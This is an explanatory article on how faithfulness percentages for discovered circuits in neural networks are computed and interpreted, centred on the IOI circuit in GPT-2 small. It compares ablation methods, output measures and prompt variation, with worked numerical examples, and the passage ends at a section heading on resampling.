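# Faithfulness percentages for discovered circuits in neural networks

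## What a circuit's faithfulness percentage measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, often single out a small part of a network, called a circuit, and propose that it carries out a particular task. To test this, they disable the rest of the network and compare the circuit's performance on the task with the whole network's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match, and papers often give it as a percentage.

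Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, reported that a circuit of 26 attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The task is to supply the next word of prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the IOI circuit as the most studied language model circuit. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use percentages of this kind. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a search for the circuits behind refusal and sycophancy in language models, counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the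 performance at stake.

### How part of a model can run on its own

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. This list is called the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds something back. An attention head carries information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mix of their contents. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit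 is a raw score, and a higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe the model as a graph, with each head or MLP as a node and an edge wherever one node's output is another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the model's input to its output, and the circuit's complement is the rest of the graph. Because every component adds to the same stream, a component can feed almost any later one, so even this small model has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Wang and colleagues use smaller nodes, each of which is one head at one token position.

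A subgraph can't run by itself because its components need input from the rest of the network. A head in layer 9, for example, takes in the sum of what all the earlier components have written, so if most of those are removed, something has to replace their output. Ablation means replacing a component's activity with such a substitute. The simplest substitute is zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on the average activity of earlier ones as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes each node's average activity over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies from prompt to prompt, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

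### The task, the heads and the reference prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words. Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops just before the receiver's name. The two names come in either order. A simple procedure gets the answer:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
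2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the one that remains (Mary).

The model's score is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the right name has the higher probability. The scale is logarithmic, so a logit difference of 3.56 on a prompt means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of them.

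The circuit has seven classes of head. Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads correspond to the three steps of the procedure. The other four classes support these heads, counteract them or serve as backups.

| Class | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
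| Induction | 4 | Produce the repeat signal by another route, with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are out of action |

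The reference prompts for the mean ablation use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Wang and colleagues call these the ABC prompts. No name repeats in them, so they have no single right answer. A name always repeats in the IOI prompts, so averaging over those would preserve the fact of repetition, and the supposedly disabled heads would still supply part of the solution. Wang and colleagues also took each average within a single template, to keep the grammatical role of each position fixed. Each average covered about seven prompts per template, according to Miller and colleagues.

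### From a logit difference of 3.56 to 87%

Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's. To obtain F(C), Wang and colleagues run the model on an IOI prompt but overwrite every attention-head node outside the circuit with its ABC average. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream. They read off the logits of the two names at the end, take the difference, and average over many prompts. The rest is arithmetic:

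- full model: F(M) = 3.56
- gap between model and circuit: |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46
- share missing: 0.46 / 3.56 = 13%
- share recovered: 100% − 13% = 87%

If the circuit falls 0.46 short of the full model's score of 3.56, it scores 3.10. On a single prompt, a score of 3.10 would make "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with about 35 times for a score of 3.56.

The published gap of 0.46 is an absolute value, though, so it would fit an overshoot to 4.02 just as well. Only the lower number, 3.10, fits the statement that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. However, an appendix table on individual heads lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing yet removed, which is 74% of 3.56. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy; perhaps the two runs used different samples of prompts.

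The size of the circuit also depends on how one counts. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit keeps each head only at the positions where it has a role. Both percentages are correct, and neither includes the MLPs.

That omission is large, because the test switched off only the other attention heads and left every MLP running, along with the embeddings and the normalisation steps between layers. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, and the model's logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model favoured "John" over "Mary". So GPT-2 small cannot do the task without its MLPs, and the 87% is the score for 26 heads working together with all 12 MLPs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They concentrated on attention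 heads because only heads move information between positions, which the task requires, and they left the MLPs for later work.

### Three claims that can rest on one number

Someone who reads that a circuit achieves 87% of a model's performance might conclude that the circuit's attention heads are enough for the task under the conditions of the test, that the model uses these heads when it does the task, or that researchers know what each head computes. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to slip from one to another in a paper. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026) judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

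The 87% directly measures how far the 26 heads suffice under the conditions of the test. The sentences came from 15 templates, the MLPs kept running, and ABC averages replaced the other heads. Those averages still carry the grammar of the sentence, and plausibly the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads may not have to work that out. Within these limits, the finding is far from trivial. Shi and colleagues tested the IOI circuit with a different ablation and found it significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. However, the circuit failed their strict test of equivalence, which requires the circuit and the model to be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.

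It is harder to tell from the 87% figure whether GPT-2 small uses these heads, because the run that produced it never disables them. The reverse experiment would test this by ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the model alone, and measuring how much performance drops. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports one score for ablating everything outside the circuit and another for ablating the circuit itself. Wang and colleagues do have evidence that particular heads matter to the intact model. When they replaced a single head's direct contribution to the output with its activity on an ABC prompt, three heads caused especially large drops in performance, and these became the Name Movers. However, that evidence comes from the search for the circuit and doesn't depend on the final percentage.

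A high score is weak support for the stronger claim that the model uses these heads and no others. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit with half as many heads (13), leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and some of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, so it recovered 97%, more than the larger circuit did. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because it tracks the model better when the same parts are removed from the circuit and the model.

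Other work suggests that this is not specific to IOI. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), using networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. These networks had only a handful of neurons, but in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Chen and colleagues report finding structurally different circuits, all sparse and faithful, for the same task in large language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness and defines it as the existence of two distinct circuits that both come within the same tolerance of the full model. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that a circuit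 is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

Joshi and colleagues use an even stricter standard for necessity, treating it as a claim that the output on a particular prompt would have been different without these components. Anyone can test this by running the same prompt again with the components ablated, but the result depends on what the experimenter holds fixed in the second run. Variengien, one of the IOI circuit's discoverers, later said his best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small reaches a high logit difference on IOI, but that many more paths matter that nobody can describe concisely.

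The 87% does not support the claim to know what each head computes, because the calculation needs only a list of which heads stay on. Swapping the Name Mover and Duplicate Token Head labels in the table would not change the result. The evidence for the labels comes from other experiments. To test the Name Movers, for instance, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through the part of the head that determines what it writes, and checked whether the same name appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name appeared more than 95% of the time for each of the three Name Movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

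They also used the proposed procedure to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised the share of prompts on which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John in the same place lowered it to 0.4%. This is decent support for the general procedure, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. Their account of the individual heads is less complete. They could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, and they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. Even a complete set of checks might not leave only one interpretation, because a single circuit in Méloux and colleagues' small networks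 usually admitted several incompatible ones.

### The choices behind the figure

In 2022 few people had tried to quantify the faithfulness of a circuit in a real language model, and the 87% is best read as a starting point. Later researchers got quite different scores for the same 26 heads. Miller and colleagues found that reasonable variations of the test can push the score above 100% or below 0%. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured 95.6% under mean ablation, yet the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still uses mean ablation to validate its circuits, though it notes that they fall short of a stricter test, causal scrubbing.

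No standard recipe exists. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers, the IOI paper among them, each differed from all the others in at least one respect. Anyone who produces a faithfulness percentage has to settle the following:

- Which prompts define the task, and which measure of the output to compare. Wang and colleagues could have taken the probability of "Mary", which averages 49% in the full model, in place of the logit difference.
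- What to ablate, and what to put in its place. The candidates for removal include whole heads, single connections and entire chains of connections; the substitute can be zero, an average, or the activity from one other prompt.
- Which score counts as 0%. For Wang and colleagues it is a tie between the two names, while *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* starts from the score of a fully corrupted run.
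- Whether to average over prompts before dividing the circuit's score by the model's, or to divide prompt by prompt and average the percentages.
- How large the circuit may grow, a choice that becomes pressing once an algorithm picks the parts and can always add more.

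## Choosing the prompts and the measure of output

A faithfulness percentage applies only to one set of prompts and one measure of the output. The 87% for the IOI circuit is an average over 15 templates, calculated from the difference between two logits. Changing the prompts or the measure can give the same 26-head circuit a very different score.

### The IOI circuit on reworded prompts

The IOI prompts come in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the answer (Mary) and B is the repeated name (John). An ABBA prompt begins "When Mary and John", and its BABA version begins "When John and Mary" but is otherwise the same. Although the three-step procedure works equally well on both, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers consistently more of the logit difference on BABA prompts. The 87% therefore depends partly on the mix of the two orders.

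Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report a similar gap for a different IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which an algorithm found using prompts in both orders. The circuit scores 0.76 on BABA prompts and 0.40 on ABBA prompts, where 1 matches the full model. Its score on the pooled prompts is 0.73, which alone would give a reader no reason to suspect the gap.

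Repeating the answer has a larger effect. The added sentence about Mary with which Wang and colleagues raised GPT-2 small's error rate to 23.4% also cut its average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. They ran only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well, on 200 prompts of each kind:

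| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The percentage climbs because the model gets worse at the task and the circuit mostly doesn't. A faithful circuit would have got worse too. (The calculation behind the 87% subtracts the size of the gap from 100%, and on the last row it would give about −59% instead of 259%.)

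Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the way the test works. In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", because both names now repeat. In the test, the heads that detect repeats receive live input only from the second "John", because only that position mattered on the original prompts, and averages replace the rest. The repeat signal therefore always points to John, and the circuit answers "Mary". When they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, plus some extra connections from the added words. So the original list of heads seems to apply to these prompts too, even though the original percentage doesn't.

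The two experiments also differ in how much one extra "Mary" lowered the model's logit difference. It fell to 1.23 with Wang and colleagues' added sentences, but only to 2.12 with Nainani and colleagues' ("Mary was happy"). The prompts may have differed in other ways, but details of wording can evidently change the model's logit difference substantially, and that difference is the denominator of the faithfulness percentage.

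### Circuits found on one wording and scored on another

Rai and colleagues tested how well circuits carry over between versions of the same task. They used four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). They wrote 32 variants of these tasks and ran them on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

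For each variant, a search algorithm called EAP-IG estimated from 600 prompts how much each edge matters to the output. The top 5% of edges became the circuit. Rai and colleagues then scored it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and on the test prompts of other variants. They measured logit difference on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score. These are some of the results for IOI in GPT-2 small, with each circuit's score on its own variant in bold:

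| Circuit found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive voice | Third person added | Filler text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| BABA | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Passive voice | 0.35 | 0.72 | **0.52** | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Third person added | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.72 |
| Filler text added | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 | **0.56** |

The ABBA circuit's score drops from 0.59 to 0.35 when the prompt includes a third person. In the last column, on prompts with filler text ("Mary was talking on the phone"), the BABA circuit scores 0.89, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.56. The search evidently missed a better circuit of the same size. A low score in this table can therefore result from a poor search or from a difference in how the model handles the two wordings.

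Rai and colleagues judged transfer by comparing each imported circuit with the circuit found on the target variant, and counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction, and 7 in neither. They take those 7 as their best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. In all three models, the pairs that failed in both directions included ordinary IOI prompts and a version with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. The drops can be large even when only one direction fails. In Qwen, a circuit found on entity-binding prompts that ask about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, where that variant's own circuit scores 0.93. Sequence-completion circuits transferred in both directions for every pair.

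Some scores in the study are negative, which means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. The lowest, −0.85, is for a third-person circuit tested on third-person prompts, and the circuit was found with EAP, a cruder search algorithm. We can learn little about transfer from a circuit that fails on the data it came from, and Rai and colleagues warn against treating such scores as evidence about mechanism.

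Rai and colleagues got more informative negative scores when they used EAP-IG to compare different tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing sequences scored −0.47 on IOI. They then ran the search on an even mixture of IOI and sequence prompts, and the resulting circuit scored 0.63 on each task. It shared about 39% of its edges with only the IOI circuit, 32% with only the sequence circuit, and 27% with both. They found similar results in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with EAP. So a high score on a varied set of prompts doesn't show that one mechanism handles them all.

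Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for a circuit. For each prompt, they record which edges seem to matter, then group prompts with similar patterns and run the usual search on each group. This separated the variants in all 7 hard pairs. The groups' circuits showed a clear division of labour in 4 of those pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in 2. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

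### How circuits and scores vary

The choice of prompts can affect a result even when the task is fixed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three effects: a new sample of prompts can yield a different circuit, rephrasing the prompts can also yield a different circuit, and the same circuit can score very differently on individual prompts.

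Drawing a new sample from the same data can change the circuit considerably. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Maxime Peyrard drew repeated samples and compared the resulting circuits. The average overlap was 0.561 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. Rai and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.58, from two halves of the same data.

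Wu and colleagues attribute part of this instability to how EAP-IG scores an edge. The algorithm moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the real one and records at each step how sensitive the output is to the edge's activity. It gives every step equal weight, even if the activity barely changed during some of them. Suppose the activity stays still in the first of two steps, where the sensitivity is 5, and rises by 3 in the second, where the sensitivity is 1. The edge contributed 0 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity and gets 3 × 3 = 9. Wu and colleagues' replacement, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activity changed during it. Across four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

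Problems caused by rephrasing are harder to fix. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them. On subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match the subject), the templates fell into two groups whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. In one case, they ran a prompt through a circuit found on a prompt with different wording. The full model gave the correct verb form a lead of 0.12 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a lead of 0.07. With the other prompt's circuit, the wrong form led by 0.22.

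Sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights, have smaller circuits, but the results don't support the hope that they would therefore use one circuit for all wordings. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar prediction error. Making the sparse models sparser raised this overlap, but it raised the overlap between unrelated tasks by a comparable amount.

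Wu and colleagues conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not be attainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They call finding such a circuit impossible in the conference listing for *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, but write in the full paper's abstract that it "may be challenging". The milder wording fits the evidence better. Nainani and colleagues found that the model uses the same heads across three kinds of IOI prompt, and it is quite possible for a model to reuse its heads while the ranking of individual edges shifts a lot.

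Scores on individual prompts vary the most, but Wu and colleagues consider this largely harmless. For one agreement prompt, the circuit's score differed from a perfect 100% by about 2,000 percentage points. They attribute such extreme scores to dividing by a very small change in the full model's output. If the model's output shifts by only 0.01 between the altered prompt and the real one, and the circuit's shifts by 0.21, the score is 2,100%, although the outputs differ by just 0.20. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's response was weak.

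The weak response has a second effect, which Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, most of the extra strength comes from the most important edges, which a small circuit includes. On a weak prompt, the many minor edges outside the circuit make up a larger share of the total, so leaving them out lowers the faithfulness percentage more. Wu and colleagues suggest plotting, for each circuit size, the worst score at that size or any larger one, which smooths out chance matches. They also prefer to average over prompts before dividing. Their analysis explains the absurd percentages well, but it doesn't show that a circuit with a good average tracks the model's output from one prompt to the next.

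### What each output measure ignores

The choice of measure is just as open. Miller and colleagues list several in earlier circuit papers, including top-k accuracy (whether the right answer is among the k highest-scoring tokens) and KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. Each measure discards something:

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The scores of the right answer and one chosen wrong answer | Every other token, so the model may prefer a third word |
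| Probability of the answer | How likely the right answer is | How the remaining probability is divided among wrong answers |
| Accuracy | Whether the right answer comes first | How narrowly it wins or loses |
| KL divergence | The probabilities of all tokens in the model and the circuit | Which tokens matter to the task, and which answer is right |
| Loss | The negative logarithm of the right answer's probability | The same as probability, but an average is more sensitive to confident mistakes |

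Different measures of output can give very different results. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three words, "Mary", "John" and "the", and two circuits that each distort its output in a different way.

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for Mary, John, the | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 6 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Logit difference (Mary − John) | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.71 | 0.12 (17%) | 0.71 (100%) |
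| Is "Mary" the top word? | Yes | No | Yes |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| Loss | 0.35 | 2.13 | 0.35 |

Circuit A has a perfect score on logit difference, yet it would nearly always continue the sentence with "the". Circuit B recovers a third of the logit difference but all of the probability, because it has only swapped the scores of the two wrong words. Both sets of numbers are correct. Logit difference is suitable for studying how the circuit chooses between two names when a name should come next, but it can't show whether the circuit would predict a name at all.

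Wang and colleagues' figures for the full model show the same thing on real prompts. With an extra mention of Mary, the logit difference falls by 65%, the probability of the right answer falls by 27% (from 0.49 to 0.36), and the wrong name is more likely than the right one on 33 times as many prompts. With an extra mention of John, the logit difference barely changes, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the probability of the right answer rises from 0.49 to 0.59.

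Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can hide large changes in output. A circuit could lose most of the logit difference on every prompt and still answer them all correctly. Accuracy also does not count the model's mistakes that a circuit reproduces, unless the researcher measures agreement with the model's answers instead of correctness. This difference matters for the IOI circuit, which reproduces few of the model's wrong answers.

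KL divergence takes in the whole output and needs no list of right and wrong answers. However, it penalises a circuit for changes that have nothing to do with the task, such as a shift between "the" and "a". Converting it to a percentage also requires deciding which divergence counts as 0% recovered. Wu and colleagues found that rounding can turn a very small probability into exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite. This happened with Pythia-160M, so they reported differences in logits or probabilities instead. Where they did try KL divergence, their conclusions stayed the same.

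### Tasks that researchers expect to understand

Researchers also choose the task, usually not at random. Wang and colleagues picked IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm solves it. They have said that they looked for a crisp task on which they expected to succeed, and compared this to searching under a streetlight. They also said that IOI is probably not typical of what language models do. They suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, well before anyone tested this systematically.

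Researchers also normally study only tasks that the model does well. Rai and colleagues dropped entity binding and addition for GPT-2 small for this reason. There is little point in explaining how a model does something it can't do, but this choice means that published scores come from behaviour that is both tidy and reliable. A high percentage on IOI is little evidence of how well a circuit of similar size would account for the model's behaviour on an ordinary sentence in a news article, and the result may not even carry over to a larger model on the same task. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of them didn't attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

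### Choosing and documenting the prompts and the measure

Researchers should decide what they are claiming about a circuit before they choose a measure. If they claim that it explains how the model chooses between two names, logit difference is a reasonable main measure, and the paper should state which wrong answer it uses. A claim that the circuit reproduces the model's next-word prediction needs a measure that covers the whole vocabulary. Reporting one measure of each kind takes almost no extra computation, because both come from the same run, and a large disagreement between them would reveal a case like Circuit A.

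The prompts should cover the wordings that the claim covers. For IOI, that means at least both name orders, with a separate score for each. Holding back a few templates during the search for the circuit allows a much stronger test than putting new names in old templates. If an algorithm found the circuit, running the search again on a fresh sample will show how much of the circuit is stable.

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform. For prompts and measures, a usable record includes:

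- the templates and word lists, the number of prompts, and any rule for discarding prompts, such as keeping only those the model gets right
- the reference prompts, which also affect what the circuit has to do
- the raw scores of the model and the circuit for each template, alongside the percentage.

The raw scores are the most important item to report, because without them a reader who sees a faithfulness of 129% can't tell whether the circuit improved or the model got worse.

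## Choosing what to ablate and what to put in its place

The 87% for the IOI circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with their averages over the ABC prompts. Cutting single connections, or using zeros instead of averages, could give a different score for the same 26 heads on the same sentences.

### Six choices in an ablation test

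Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices, each of which affects what information still reaches the output.

| Choice | Options | Effect on what still flows |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Everything inside a kept unit stays live, whether or not the task needs it |
| Component | Nodes, edges or paths | An ablated node sends its substitute to all later components, and an ablated edge sends it to only one |
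| Substitute value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Some substitutes keep whatever is the same on every prompt, and others remove it |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | A kept head works everywhere in the sentence, or only where it has a role |
| Direction | Ablate on a real prompt, or restore on an altered one | The run starts with the task information present, or with it missing |
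| Set | The circuit or its complement | The test measures what happens without the circuit, or what the circuit can do without the rest |

An ablation can target a single input to a head rather than the whole head. The query and keys determine where a head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Miller and colleagues treat these as three separate inputs. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Movers through the query, so a fine-grained test can keep that connection and cut the ones that would change what the Name Movers copy.

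The choice between nodes and edges matters because a kept node still sends live output to every later component. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating nodes, so the test left intact some connections that their diagram omits, such as the direct ones from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers. Ablating edges cuts these too. Path ablation is finer-grained still, because a head can send live output along one chain of connections and a substitute along another. Causal scrubbing works at this level. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left path ablation out of their experiments.

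Direction and set combine into four tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | If the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Altered | Restore the circuit's activity from the real prompt | Performance returns |
| Real | Ablate the complement | Performance holds up |
| Altered | Restore the complement's activity from the real prompt | Performance stays poor |

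The two middle tests both measure whether the circuit is enough, but the second is stricter about the route information takes. In the first, a researcher restores a head's activity in an altered run. The restored information can leave along any of the head's connections, and components outside the circuit can process it. In the second, the researcher starts from the real prompt and ablates every edge outside the circuit, so information can reach the output only through the circuit.

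### Zeros, noise and averages

Zero ablation needs no reference prompts, and it removes everything a component would have contributed. This suits a researcher who wants to know how much of a behaviour the circuit could produce from scratch. But zero has no special meaning inside most networks. If a component's activity always lies between 9 and 11, later components have never received anything like 0 from it, so setting it to 0 may harm performance for reasons that have little to do with the missing information.

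The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more on some tasks than others. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, compared the two on circuits of attention heads that their own search method had found. Mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness on Greater-Than (completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one) and Docstring (filling in variable names in the description of a Python function). On IOI, the two gave about the same faithfulness.

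With noise ablation, a researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of some input words, runs the model, and uses the resulting activity as the substitute. This can also push the model outside its normal range. It may not remove all the information either, because a noisy embedding is still partly the original and the model can recover some of the information from it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried it on GPT-2 XL with factual prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the words that name the subject lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing those words with a constant lowered it to 8.7%.

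Mean ablation keeps the model closer to its usual activity, but the choice of reference prompts determines what information it removes. In an early version of their test, Wang and colleagues averaged over the IOI prompts themselves and found that ablating the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads had little effect. The average still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one, so the ablated heads kept part of their function. They switched to the ABC prompts to remove that signal as well.

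An average over unrelated web text would remove even more, including much of the grammar that all the templates share. "Mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully describe a test unless the researcher also says which inputs the mean is taken over.

### One circuit, three substitutes

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on a prompt, of which the circuit contributes 2.4. Some parts outside the circuit contribute 1.0, both on this prompt and on every reference prompt. Other outside parts contribute 0.6 on this prompt, but on a reference prompt they contribute either +0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, so they average zero over the reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces the activity of all the outside parts with their activity on one reference prompt.

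| | Circuit | Constant part | Varying part | Score | Share of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Mean ablation | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| Resample, draw of +0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Resample, draw of −0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 2.8 | 70% |

The circuit is the same in every row. It scores 25 points higher under mean ablation than under zero ablation because mean ablation keeps the constant part of the ablated components' output, and the effect of that part counts toward the circuit's score.

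Resampling gives 100% or 70% on a single run but averages 85% over many runs, the same as mean ablation. The two agree because the model in the example adds its parts together. In general, if f(v) is the score when the varying part has the value v, mean ablation computes f(E[v]), the score at the average value, and resampling estimates E[f(v)], the average of the scores. These are equal whenever f is linear.

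Real networks are nonlinear. Suppose a later component passes on positive values of v unchanged but blocks negative ones. The full model still scores 4.0 and mean ablation still gives 3.4. Resampling gives 4.0 for a draw of +0.6 and 3.4 for a draw of −0.6, an average of 3.7, or 92.5%. If the later component doubles negative values instead of blocking them, the two draws give 4.0 and 2.2, an average of 3.1, or 77.5%. Resampling can therefore score higher or lower than mean ablation, and you can't tell which from the circuit alone.

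### Redwood's case for resampling

In an appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, gives three objections to using zero or mean ablation to test a claim that some component doesn't matter.

First, both substitutes can take a model outside its normal range for no good reason. The average of realistic values may not be realistic. For example, if a component's activity, plotted in two dimensions, always falls on a ring, its mean is in the empty middle.

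As a result, mean ablation can raise or lower the measured performance. The appendix describes a model that predicts a number and happens to predict too high whenever a certain module is fixed at its mean, which never occurred in training. The module is irrelevant to the prompts under study. If the model already tends to guess too high on those prompts, mean ablation makes its errors worse and the module looks important. If the model tends to guess too low, the same ablation improves its predictions. Replacing the module's activity with random samples of its real activity avoids both errors.

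The third objection is that a constant removes variation the model depends on, and the model may have a way to compensate. In the appendix's example, a model trained with dropout (randomly switching off components) normally uses modules M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant. A resampled value doesn't trigger the fallback, so the model uses the wrong information from M2 and performance drops.

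The appendix describes this example as somewhat unrealistic, but GPT-2 small has similar components, the Backup Name Mover Heads. A researcher who mean-ablates the regular Name Movers and sees only a modest drop could easily underestimate their importance.

These are good reasons not to trust a mean-ablation result by itself, but they are weaker reasons to use resampling in every test, because a resampled value introduces information of its own.

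### What resampling inserts

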